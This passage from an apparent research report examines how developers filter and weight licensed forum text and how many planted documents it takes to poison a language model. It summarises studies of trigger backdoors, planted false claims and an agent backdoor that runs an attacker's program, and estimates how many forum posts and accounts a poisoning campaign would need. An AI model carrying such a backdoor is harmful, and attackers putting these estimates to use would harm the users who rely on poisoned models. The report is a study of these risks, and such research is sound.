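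Researchers have also graded some of the EU summaries poorly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, give a method for grading them on transparency and usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies the method to the 80 summaries the group has found so far. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+. Two models from Pleias, a small French developer, received an A+ for both. A low grade means that a summary is vague, but its developer may still filter carefully.

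By August 2026, AIAL had found no developer that named the specific websites it crawled, although the EU form asks for the most relevant domains. AIAL cites Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic as an example, because Anthropic did not state in its summary whether it had crawled Reddit. If a chatbot learned something from a Reddit post, nobody outside the company could tell whether the post had been licensed or crawled.

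Developers have reasons not to describe their filters in detail, since filters are part of what makes one model better than another and a detailed account would also help attackers. Competition can't be the whole explanation, though, because a developer could report the share of each source it kept without revealing how it chose what to keep.

### Apple's licensed publishers

Apple is a partial exception. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Apple put its crawled pages through text extraction, safety and profanity filters, removal of duplicates, quality filters that combined rules with trained classifiers, and decontamination, which removes passages that overlap with the tests used to measure models. Of these steps, the report describes only decontamination for the text Apple licensed from publishers.

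Apple may have applied other filters to the licensed text without listing them. It did say that it added the licensed articles in the two later stages of pretraining because they were long, varied and of high quality. This is the clearest public statement by a large company that it favors licensed text in training.

The case is limited evidence about forums, because Apple was writing about publishers, whose staff edit articles before publication, and the amount of text was small. A developer could reasonably trust edited articles and still screen Reddit posts closely.

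### How open recipes treat Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia

Outsiders can't see how a developer filters a licensed feed, because the best-known open collections don't contain one. As Graf and colleagues note, the DCLM and FineWeb collections come entirely from Common Crawl, which also supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Olmo 3. The nearest equivalents to a licensed feed are archives and data dumps of Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, which several open recipes treat as separate sources.

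Dolma, a collection of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute built for its first OLMo models, is the most useful of these. For its Reddit portion, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) started with 378 million posts from the Pushshift archive, dating from 2005 to March 2023. They treated each submission and comment as a separate document because models trained that way did better in their tests than models trained on whole threads.

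They then applied rules that no crawler could have applied to an ordinary web page. They dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, comments with fewer than three votes, posts deleted by their authors or removed by moderators, posts marked as adult, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult communities. They also ran the Reddit posts through the same classifiers for hateful and sexual language that they used on web pages.

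These rules are stricter in some ways than the filters on crawled pages. Dolma's 500-character minimum is roughly 90 words. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged about 37 words and could pass the crawl filters because they were part of a longer page. Comments of that length would fail as separate Reddit records, as would a one-sentence claim about kettles. A longer false post that a few readers upvoted could pass, because length and votes don't show whether a claim is true.

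Soldaini and colleagues filtered Wikipedia, a trusted source, much more lightly than web text when they built Dolma. They dropped Wikipedia pages of 25 words or fewer but did not apply the toxicity filtering they used on web pages. This is probably because a toxicity classifier would remove sound articles about slurs, war crimes or sexual health, and Wikipedia's editors already deal with abuse. The lighter filtering would make no difference to the kettle claim, which is polite, but it could matter for poisoned text containing abuse or explicit material.

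The training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, described in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), shows the same contrast for Stack Exchange. Meta filtered crawled pages by language, removed duplicates and used a small language model to screen out poor pages. For Stack Exchange, it kept the 28 largest sites, removed the HTML tags and sorted the answers to each question by score, which put badly rated answers last but did not remove them.

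*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent collection, made only from openly licensed and public-domain text. It keeps each Stack Exchange question with its answers and the comments on them, placing the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes. A false answer could therefore enter the collection, but any comment pointing out the mistake would enter with it.

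| Text | Recipe | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Dolma | Rules on length, symbols and repetition; language filter; removal of duplicates; toxicity filter |
| Reddit | Dolma | Rules on length and votes; removed posts, adult posts and banned communities dropped; toxicity filter |
| Wikipedia | Dolma | Very short pages dropped; no toxicity filter |
| Web pages | LLaMA | Language filter; removal of duplicates; quality filter |
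| Stack Exchange | LLaMA | 28 largest sites kept; page code removed; answers sorted by score |
| Stack Exchange | Common Pile | Full threads kept, with comments; accepted answer first |
| Web pages | Olmo 3 | Rules; language filter; removal of duplicates; quality filter |
| Wikipedia | Olmo 3 | Markup removed; very short pages dropped |

The recipes suggest that developers tend to write specific rules for sites they know well. The rules are stricter for sites they trust less. Reddit got a long list of conditions, Wikipedia got almost none, and Stack Exchange was in between.

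None of these teams had paid for the text, so their recipes can't show how buying text affects a developer's judgement of it. The teams also had less information than a paying customer receives. Dolma's Reddit posts came from an outside archive, without the extra signals that Google gets through Reddit's Data API.

### Why weight matters as well as filtering

Filtering decides whether a text gets into the training data, and weight decides how often the model trains on it. For the kettle post, the two combine simply:

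expected passes = P(included) × number of times the text is repeated

Suppose a poisoned post has a 10 per cent chance of being included by either route. If the developer trains on crawled pages once and on the forum's text three times, the model will train on the post an average of 0.1 times through the crawl and 0.3 times through the licensed feed. The feed would deliver three times as much poison on average, even though both filters are equally strict.

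In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues published the full training mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote that they sampled datasets more often if they considered them better, whatever their size. OpenAI has not published the full mixtures for its recent models.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training text | Average passes over each document |
|---|---|---|---|
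| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

The model saw an average Wikipedia article 3.4 times during training and an average Common Crawl page 0.44 times, and it saw fewer than half of the crawled pages at all. A false paragraph would therefore have had about eight times as much exposure in Wikipedia as on a crawled page, before counting any difference in filtering.

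OpenAI also trained a classifier to recognise crawled pages that resembled its trusted collections, but the collections themselves went into the mixture without having to pass it. Reddit's users had some influence on this process, because WebText2 consisted of web pages they had linked to. The original WebText kept only pages whose links had received at least three votes. Those votes selected linked pages rather than Reddit posts, but they still raised a page's weight in the mixture several times over.

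OpenAI gave Books2 the same share of the training text as Books1, but Books2 was much larger, so each of its books appeared in training less than once on average. The size of a source therefore limits how often a developer can repeat it.

Developers may also filter the two main sellers of forum text differently because of their size. Stack Overflow's 59 million questions and answers, at an assumed average of 200 tokens each, total about 12 billion tokens, which a developer could repeat several times without taking up much of a training run. Reddit's 26 billion posts and comments, at an assumed 40 tokens each, total about a trillion. Repeating all of that would take up a large part of any training run, so a developer would have to pick out the better posts first. A planted Reddit post is therefore more likely than a planted Stack Overflow answer to face a strict filter, and less likely to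 gain from repetition.

Other open recipes vary in how often they repeat each source. In *The Pile* (2020), Gao, Biderman and colleagues repeated Wikipedia three times and Stack Exchange twice for each pass over their crawled pages. LLaMA was trained on Wikipedia about two and a half times but on Stack Exchange only about once, roughly the same as its crawled text. Kandpal and colleagues set their mixture by judgement, repeating some small, well-regarded sources and cutting back some very large ones.

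Newer recipes give extra weight to individual documents as well as to whole sources. Olmo 3's training data, for example, repeats the highest-scoring crawled pages. This reduces the advantage of a trusted source, because a crawled page can now get the same extra weight, and a clear forum answer can be repeated even if it wasn't licensed.

Mid-training is a stronger way of giving text extra weight. Olmo 3's mid-training stage was so small that a passage of a given length made up 59 times as large a share of it as of pretraining. The effect on the model isn't necessarily 59 times as large, but the passage also arrives late in training, when models seem to memorise best.

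Olmo 2, the previous generation, included Stack Exchange answers and Wikipedia articles in its mid-training mixture alongside high-scoring web pages. Along with Apple's account, this makes it likely that some commercial developers also use licensed text late in training. Anthropic could be one of them. It says in its training notice that it may use the same material at more than one stage, but doesn't say which material or how often.

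### The case that bought text gets lighter treatment

Sellers encourage buyers to trust their text. When Stack Overflow and OpenAI announced their contract in May 2024, they promised OpenAI's customers an "accurate and vetted data foundation". According to an editor's note on OpenAI's copy, the announcement first appeared on Stack Overflow's site, so the description apparently began with the seller and the buyer repeated it. Stack Overflow's chief executive also called the data "vetted, trusted, and accurate".

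Neither company explained what the vetting involved. The 59 million questions and answers they cite are roughly the site's whole public archive, including answers that users voted down and questions that nobody answered. "Vetted" therefore seems to mean only that the posts come from a site where people can vote and flag, not that someone checked each answer. A developer who took the word literally might decide further checks were unnecessary.

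Text from these sites would tend to score well even if a developer put it through the same filters as crawled text, because Reddit users helped to supply the examples of good text for the Olmo 3 and GPT-3 classifiers.

Some of the usual filtering steps would also remove less from a licensed feed. A structured record has no menus or page code to remove, and a blocklist of bad websites is useless when every post comes from one approved site. The survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured on crawled pages give a rough idea of how much the buyer's choice of filters matters. A comment planted on an English page had about a 10 per cent chance of getting through. Dropping text extraction raises that to about 14 per cent (0.288 × 0.471), and dropping the quality classifier as well raises it to about 29 per cent. These rates are for whole web pages and could be far off for single posts.

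Most forum comments are short, so a minimum length written for web pages could throw away much of what a buyer paid for, which gives the buyer a practical reason to relax that filter. The buyer could lower the minimum, which lets in a single planted sentence. It could also join the replies into threads, in which case a planted reply passes or fails along with the replies around it, as it does on a crawled page.

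Money probably also affects how heavily licensed text is filtered, although this is harder to show. If OpenAI pays Reddit the outside estimate of about $70 million a year, and users add about four billion posts and comments a year, each new item costs a little under two cents. If a filter kept only one in ten, each item kept would cost about 17 cents. In principle this shouldn't affect the choice of filter, because the fee is the same however much the developer discards, and it also covers the archive and the right to display posts. But a team that argued for an expensive contract may be reluctant to report that it discarded nine-tenths of the data.

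A developer may also get the same post from both a licensed feed and a crawl. If the developer filters each source before combining them and removing duplicates, the post needs to pass only one of the two sets of filters. Strict filters on the crawl would then do little to keep out a post that weak filters on the feed let through.

### The case that it gets equal or stricter treatment

A buyer of the feed can filter posts by their scores and other signals that crawlers seldom collect. Dolma's rules show what a research team could do with only some of these signals, and a company spending tens of millions of dollars a year could afford to do much more.

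These signals would catch different kinds of poison than web filters do. A quality classifier scores each text on its own, so it can't distinguish an honest mistake from a false claim planted in fifty posts. A rule based on accounts could flag several new users who all praised Tarnwick kettles in the same week. It is not publicly known whether buyers receive enough information about accounts to apply such a rule.

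Votes protect against planted posts less than they appear to, because voters seldom penalize machine-written text and attackers can fake votes. A low minimum score, such as Dolma's three votes, mainly removes posts that nobody noticed, and a minimum high enough to remove most planted posts would also remove most honest ones.

Developers may also find it simplest to send everything through one set of filters, since running a filter takes little compute and a single process is easier to maintain than one for each supplier. OpenAI's sentence about its text mixture and Google's single paragraph on processing are consistent with this arrangement. They are also consistent with a system that uses many different thresholds, because a company can truthfully describe all its data as filtered even if it filters some of it lightly.

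The higher quality of licensed text can also make lighter filtering unnecessary. If good forum text already scores highly, a developer can keep it without loosening its classifier and let the ordinary filter discard the rest. The developer may still have reason to loosen rules about length or symbols, because those do remove useful posts and code.

### The most likely answer

Large developers filter licensed text, but probably not in the same way as crawled pages. Lighter filtering is the better guess for edited text from publishers, because Apple's account points in that direction and open recipes have looser rules for the sources their developers trust most. For Reddit, heavier filtering by length, votes and removed posts is more likely, because the site is large, uneven in quality and easy to filter by its own signals. Stack Overflow is the hardest to judge, because open recipes have kept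 its answers with few conditions, but its buyers also receive scores and edit histories that they could use for filtering.

There is better evidence that developers give trusted sources extra weight in training than that they filter them more lightly. The extra weight appears in GPT-3's published mixture, in several open recipes and in Apple's placement of licensed articles, and a developer who believes a source is good would naturally give it more weight. A planted answer on a trusted site could therefore gain more influence from being repeated or placed late in training than from lighter filtering. This is still an inference about the companies that now hold the forum contracts, because none of them has published its current mixture.

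Outsiders lack the figures needed to test these guesses. The most useful would be the share of each licensed source that survives filtering, the share of English crawled pages that does, and how many times the model trains on each. For a forum, it would also help to know whether the buyer filters single posts or whole threads, and whether it uses votes. Even a low survival rate would not show that filtering removes poisoned text, because a filter can discard nine-tenths of a feed as dull or badly written and still keep well-written false claims.

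## How many planted documents does it take to change a model?

A planted text that gets through the filters still has to change the model. Researchers have measured how much text that takes by putting poisoned documents straight into training sets. The smallest number that has worked in pretraining is 250 documents, for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. A backdoor more useful to an attacker needed far more, and in one recent test the effect of false claims mostly faded in post-training. None of the pretrained models had more than 13 billion parameters, which is probably small compared with the models that the main AI companies sell.

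### Poisoning one token in a thousand

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then turned the models into assistants with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider wouldn't know which chat format a developer uses, so the researchers wrote the documents in the formats of other models.

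They tried four effects in separate models, and three of them lasted through post-training.

| Planted effect | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers to triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which can expose private instructions | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Harmful answers | Yes | No measurable increase |
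| False comparisons | No | A consistent lean towards the planted side |

Planting harmful answers changed the models, but their replies to triggered requests were often nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had too little pretraining to learn anything as complicated as a coherent harmful answer. The false comparisons covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. After post-training, the largest model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

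For a large model, 0.1 per cent of the training data is a lot of text. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so 0.1 per cent would be 5.9 billion. If an average Reddit post or comment has 40 tokens, as assumed earlier, that is almost 150 million posts and comments, or about two weeks of everything Reddit's users write.

The researchers also reduced the share of poisoned data used for the gibberish backdoor. The effect was still clear at 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. Because every model had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the results could not show whether the attack needed about a million poisoned tokens or one in every hundred thousand. The second would be much harder to achieve for a large model.

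### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They gave larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models.

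The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 documents the attack failed.

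The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The result fits the earlier experiments reasonably well. Poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them held 168,000 tokens and 250 held 420,000. Zhang and colleagues had found a threshold between 100,000 and a million tokens, using different models and differently written poison. However, they measured the effect after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before.

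A second set of experiments tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the backdoor's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on.

Packing many poisoned documents into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update, made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Forum posts would normally be scattered through the training data, which makes the poisoning more effective.

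### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found similar behaviour in supervised fine-tuning, where the data is much smaller. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, with some poisoned ones that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. A formula fitted to the results describes how little the amount of clean data mattered:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

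Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Under the formula, a success rate of 80 per cent requires about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one summarises their data and may not hold outside the range they tested.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 examples with a different kind of poison. They added a trigger word to harmful questions and trained the model to answer only "Sure", so the data contained no harmful answers. Above the threshold, the attack's success hardly depended on the size of the dataset (1,000 to 10,000 examples) or the model (1 billion to 8 billion parameters). The Llama models often went on to give harmful answers, but GPT-3.5 tended to say "Sure" and stop. So the same number of examples was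 enough to plant the trigger in both, while the harm depended on how thoroughly the developer had trained the model to refuse.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), another fine-tuning study, describes attempts to pass misaligned behaviour from one model to another through training examples. In sets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned ones had no effect, and between 750 and 3,000 had a weak effect that did not appear in every run. With about 2,000 poisoned examples in larger sets of 100,000 or 300,000, the effect appeared in every run. More clean data therefore seems to have made the poisoning more effective, which would not be expected if the effect depended only on the number of poisoned examples or only on their share of the set.

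These results matter for forum text only if developers fine-tune on licensed posts, as Reddit suggests some of its buyers do.

### Why a count may matter more than a share

The most likely explanation is that adding clean text makes the poison a smaller share of the data without directly undoing what the model learned from it. Each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. The billions of clean tokens between two poisoned documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model anything that contradicts the link.

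Training on clean text weakens the backdoor slightly, since every update changes parameters that the backdoor also uses. Souly and colleagues saw the German backdoor fade slowly when they continued training on clean data alone. But larger models also learn more from each example, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. This would explain why the number of documents needed stays about the same as models grow, but nobody has shown that the effects still cancel out at much larger sizes.

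When an attacker wants to make the model worse in general, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than a matching model trained without poison. The damage followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

In this formula, ε is the share of poisoned tokens, and C and a are fitted to the results. If training responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, the exponent a would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time.

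Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, and a quantity q describes how rare they are. The damage is proportional to the poisoned fraction of the data raised to a power, which is q/(q + 2) if the model is large relative to its data and 2 − 2/q if data is plentiful. For q = 3, a tenfold cut in the poisoned fraction would reduce the damage about 4 times for the large model and about 21 times with plentiful data. In both cases the damage shrinks as the poison becomes a smaller part of the data, so a few thousand forum posts could not noticeably degrade a large model.

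### Planted claims

Belief manipulation, such as the Tarnwick claim, has no trigger, so the model will also learn from clean text on the same subject. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of poison with comments that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna.

The experiment used models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, pretrained on roughly 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the tokens. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples. As in the earlier printer example, the score was how often the model preferred the planted claim. Models trained without poison scored between 51 and 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

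At the highest dose, poisoning raised the score by about 19 to 21 points in the models that had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning, the increase was 7.4 points in the smallest model but only 0.9 and 2.6 points in the two largest. With 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The same results give a rough test of whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters for claims. The table compares models trained on similar amounts of poison but very different amounts of text. The token totals are calculated from the sizes and shares that Graf and colleagues report.

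| Parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 points | +5.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |

The first two models shifted by about the same amount before fine-tuning, although the larger one had trained on 11 times as much text. The other two differed more, so dilution may have had some effect. Overall, the amount of poison predicts the shift before fine-tuning better than its share of the training data does. After fine-tuning, the larger model in each comparison kept much less of the shift.

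In one respect, the design probably makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts in each experiment, apparently repeating them many times to reach the chosen dose. If each text is about 50 tokens long, the lowest dose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model would be about 10,000 comments, or 260 copies of each text. A developer who removes duplicates would discard nearly all of them, so a real attacker would have to write thousands of different comments.

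The fading also conflicts with the 2024 results, in which false comparisons survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used preference tuning as well as supervised fine-tuning, which one might expect to remove more of the poison. The two teams fine-tuned on different conversations, which could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

All these comparisons involve subjects that people discuss constantly online. A model's training data includes a great deal about Boeing and Texas but probably very little about an obscure kettle brand like Tarnwick, so false claims about Tarnwick might take fewer planted documents to instill and might last longer. But most text about kettles and hard water would contradict the claim that Tarnwick kettles never need descaling, and the model might apply that general knowledge to Tarnwick.

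### A backdoor in an agent

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a much more dangerous behaviour in an agent that carries out tasks by typing computer commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1 per cent poison, then put each model through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data.

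The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text already on the target's computers, in this case a certain kind of file path. The study also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were invented transcripts in which an agent responds to the trigger. Others were ordinary prose, in styles that included forum answers, that stated the planted rule as fact.

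| Trigger | Prose that states the rule | Invented transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model at the highest dose, after all post-training. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent typed the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. They argue that this is a fair measure because many users would run the agent many times. On a single try, which is the relevant measure for a person who meets the trigger once, the best attack succeeded 50.9 per cent of the time and the rare string 1.8 per cent.

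Prose probably worked better than transcripts because it taught the model a fact it could use in any conversation, while transcripts taught a pattern that clean fine-tuning easily replaced. This is worrying for forums, since a plain explanation looks much more like an ordinary answer than a transcript does. The backdoor was also hard to notice in ordinary use, because after post-training the poisoned agents almost never typed the harmful command without the trigger and scored about as well as clean agents on normal tasks.

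The dose was very high, however. Based on the reported figures, 0.1 per cent works out to about 500,000 documents of around 200 tokens each. The researchers also tried lower doses, mostly in single runs.

| Documents | Runs | Success within 32 tries, after all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0%, 0%, 0.1% and 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |
| About 500,000, rare string, 4 billion parameters | 3 | 3.8% to 20.0% |
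| About 500,000, ordinary text, 4 billion parameters | 3 | 87.9% to 96.7% |

The 1.4 per cent at 2,500 documents came from one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. The model produced no harmful commands on the clean version of the same tasks, so the effect seems real, but it amounts to 0.07 per cent on a single try. A run with 20 times as many documents did worse.

Chance has a large influence on these figures. The 20.8 per cent came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while three runs at that size with ten times as many poisoned documents gave between 0.3 and 9.4 per cent. The model with the higher result trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but its share of poison was still lower, so neither the count nor the share explains the result.

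The ordinary-text trigger was by far the more effective, but the largest model was tested with it only at 250 documents and at about 500,000. The success rate was 0 per cent at 250 and 92.7 per cent at about 500,000, so the threshold could be anywhere between. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 2,500 documents also failed. Testing 10,000 or 100,000 documents would clarify the danger more than another test at 250 or 500,000.

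### Why harder behaviours need more documents

Gibberish is an easy target because almost any wrong output will do, so the model only has to learn to stop making sense when the trigger appears. The agent, by contrast, had to reproduce an exact command in situations that never appeared in the poisoned documents, and in a conversation format introduced only later.

Post-training also counteracts some planted behaviours more directly than others. Developers don't normally train a model on how to respond to a meaningless string, so nothing replaces the gibberish response. Safety training consists largely of examples of the model refusing harmful requests, and the planted harmful answers did not last through it. An agent learns thousands of correct commands during fine-tuning, which compete with the planted one.

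In a related test, Souly and colleagues took models poisoned with their German backdoor and fine-tuned them on examples in which the model answered German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5, and in Pythia the rate fell to almost zero. But the researchers knew what they were trying to remove, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists would be less likely to include the right examples.

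Ordinary post-training removes less of a backdoor. The models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) started with a backdoor that worked every time. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut its success rate to 40 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, the rates were 44 and 55 per cent. A version of the backdoor designed to persist ended at 81 and 74 per cent. These models had a complete backdoor at the start, whereas a few forum posts might leave only a weak one.

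### What the results mean for larger models

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out two limits of the 250-document result. The backdoor only produced gibberish, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial models. Many commercial models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and none of the pretraining experiments described here tested that design.

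Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough across a 43-fold range of training data, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It is plausible that 250 would also be enough for Olmo 3, but this is an extrapolation, because Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens are about 23 times the largest amount they tested. If 250 were enough, the poison would make up about one token in 14 million.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. The agent backdoor grew stronger with size, from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable. Planted claims faded more in larger models after fine-tuning, and the 2024 experiments showed no clear pattern except that prompt leaking grew worse with size. Each of these trends may hold for its own kind of poison.

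Commercial post-training is probably also much more extensive than that of Hu and colleagues, who used about 150,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and only 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. None of the four pretraining experiments included a separate mid-training phase, in which developers may give trusted sources extra weight. An experiment at 13 billion parameters therefore cannot show that a large commercial model would be safe, or that 250 posts would poison it.

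### From documents to posts

The number of posts an attacker needs is the number of documents needed divided by the inclusion probability, as in the earlier estimate for crawled pages. The table compares that estimate for 250 documents with one for a licensed forum. The forum row is illustrative. It assumes, as in the earlier invented example, that half of the posts stay up and the feed delivers 90 per cent of those, but here 30 per cent of the delivered posts pass the developer's filters.

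| Text planted on | Inclusion probability | Needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page, including those without comments | 0.13% | About 190,000 pages |
| A crawled page that takes comments | 4% | About 6,300 comments |
| A licensed forum (illustration) | 13.5% | About 1,850 posts |

The last figure is close to the 1,700 comments that the Zurich researchers posted in about four months, so a small team could write that many. But the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table keeps delivery at 90 per cent and varies the other two factors. The 38 per cent account survival rate comes from the Zurich case, and the other values are invented.

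| Posts that stay up | Delivered posts that survive the filters | Inclusion probability | Posts needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.45% | About 56,000 |
| 38% | 10% | 3.4% | About 7,300 |
| 50% | 30% | 13.5% | About 1,850 |
| 90% | 60% | 48.6% | About 510 |

Changing a model takes from about 500 to 56,000 planted posts, depending mostly on how many the buyer's filters remove. No buyer has published how much of a licensed feed passes its filters.

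These are averages. If each post had an independent 13.5 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker would need a little over 2,000 posts to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least 250 through. But the posts would not be independent. A moderator who notices one suspicious account may find the others, and a filter that rejects one post will probably reject similar ones, so a campaign is likely to succeed or fail as a whole.

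Repetition could reduce the number of posts an attacker needs. If a developer trained on the forum's text three times, and a repeated document had as much effect as a new one, the attacker would need about 620 posts instead of 1,850. Repeated texts did shift the models in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, but nobody has compared repeated poison with the same amount of varied poison.

### Why the 1,850 figure is too low

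Posts are usually much shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted had only about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters most, an attacker would need about 8,400 such comments in the training data to match 250 long documents, which means about 62,000 posts at an inclusion probability of 13.5 per cent. If the number of separate documents matters more, as the experiment with crowded batches suggests, the attacker would need closer to 250 comments in the training data. None of these experiments varied the length of the poisoned documents while keeping everything else the same.

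The kind of text is a bigger problem. The documents that worked at a dose of 250 were largely random tokens, and a long post of nonsense on a forum would trigger spam filters and draw moderators' attention. If a model rewrote the post, nearly all of the nonsense would be lost. The 13.5 per cent might be reasonable for a well-written answer, but it is far too high for gibberish. Fluent prose is more likely to reach the model, but the experiments with prose used much larger doses.

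| Documents in training | Result in the experiments | Posts needed at 4% | Posts needed at 13.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Gibberish backdoor worked; agent backdoor failed | 6,300 | 1,850 |
| 2,500 | Agent backdoor: 1.4% at most | 63,000 | 19,000 |
| 50,000 | Agent backdoor: 0.6% to 20.8% | 1.3 million | 370,000 |
| 500,000 | Agent backdoor: 92.7% for the best trigger | 12.5 million | 3.7 million |

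The agent documents were around 200 tokens long, about the length of a detailed forum answer, so in the lower rows one document corresponds more closely to one post. Spread over a year, 370,000 posts would be about 1,000 a day, less than 0.01 per cent of what Reddit's users write, so the volume alone might not stand out. At 50 posts per account, as in the Zurich experiment, the attacker would need about 7,400 accounts and would have to keep Reddit from linking them.

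The kettle campaign is harder to hide because all its posts are about the same product. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was roughly 10,000 comments, which would take about 77,000 posts at 13.5 per cent. That dose moved the model's preference by 2.3 points after fine-tuning. To have a similar effect on a model of that size, an attacker would have to post about Tarnwick kettles more than 200 times a day for a year, and people on a home-appliance forum would surely notice.

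## Has text planted on these sites already reached AI systems?

Forum text has reached AI answers through retrieval, and companies now pay to have promotional posts planted where chatbots will find them. There is less evidence that planted text has affected models through training. Text from Reddit and Wikipedia has, or very probably has, affected models by accident, but there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a commercial model through a licensed feed.

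| Case | Route | Did the writers mean to change an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit usernames in OpenAI's vocabulary | Training | No |
| Gambling and pornography phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary | Training | Probably not; such spam usually targets search engines |
| Invented history on Chinese Wikipedia | Training, very probably | No |
| Glue on pizza | Retrieval | No, it was a joke |
| The Pravda network | Mostly retrieval | Disputed |
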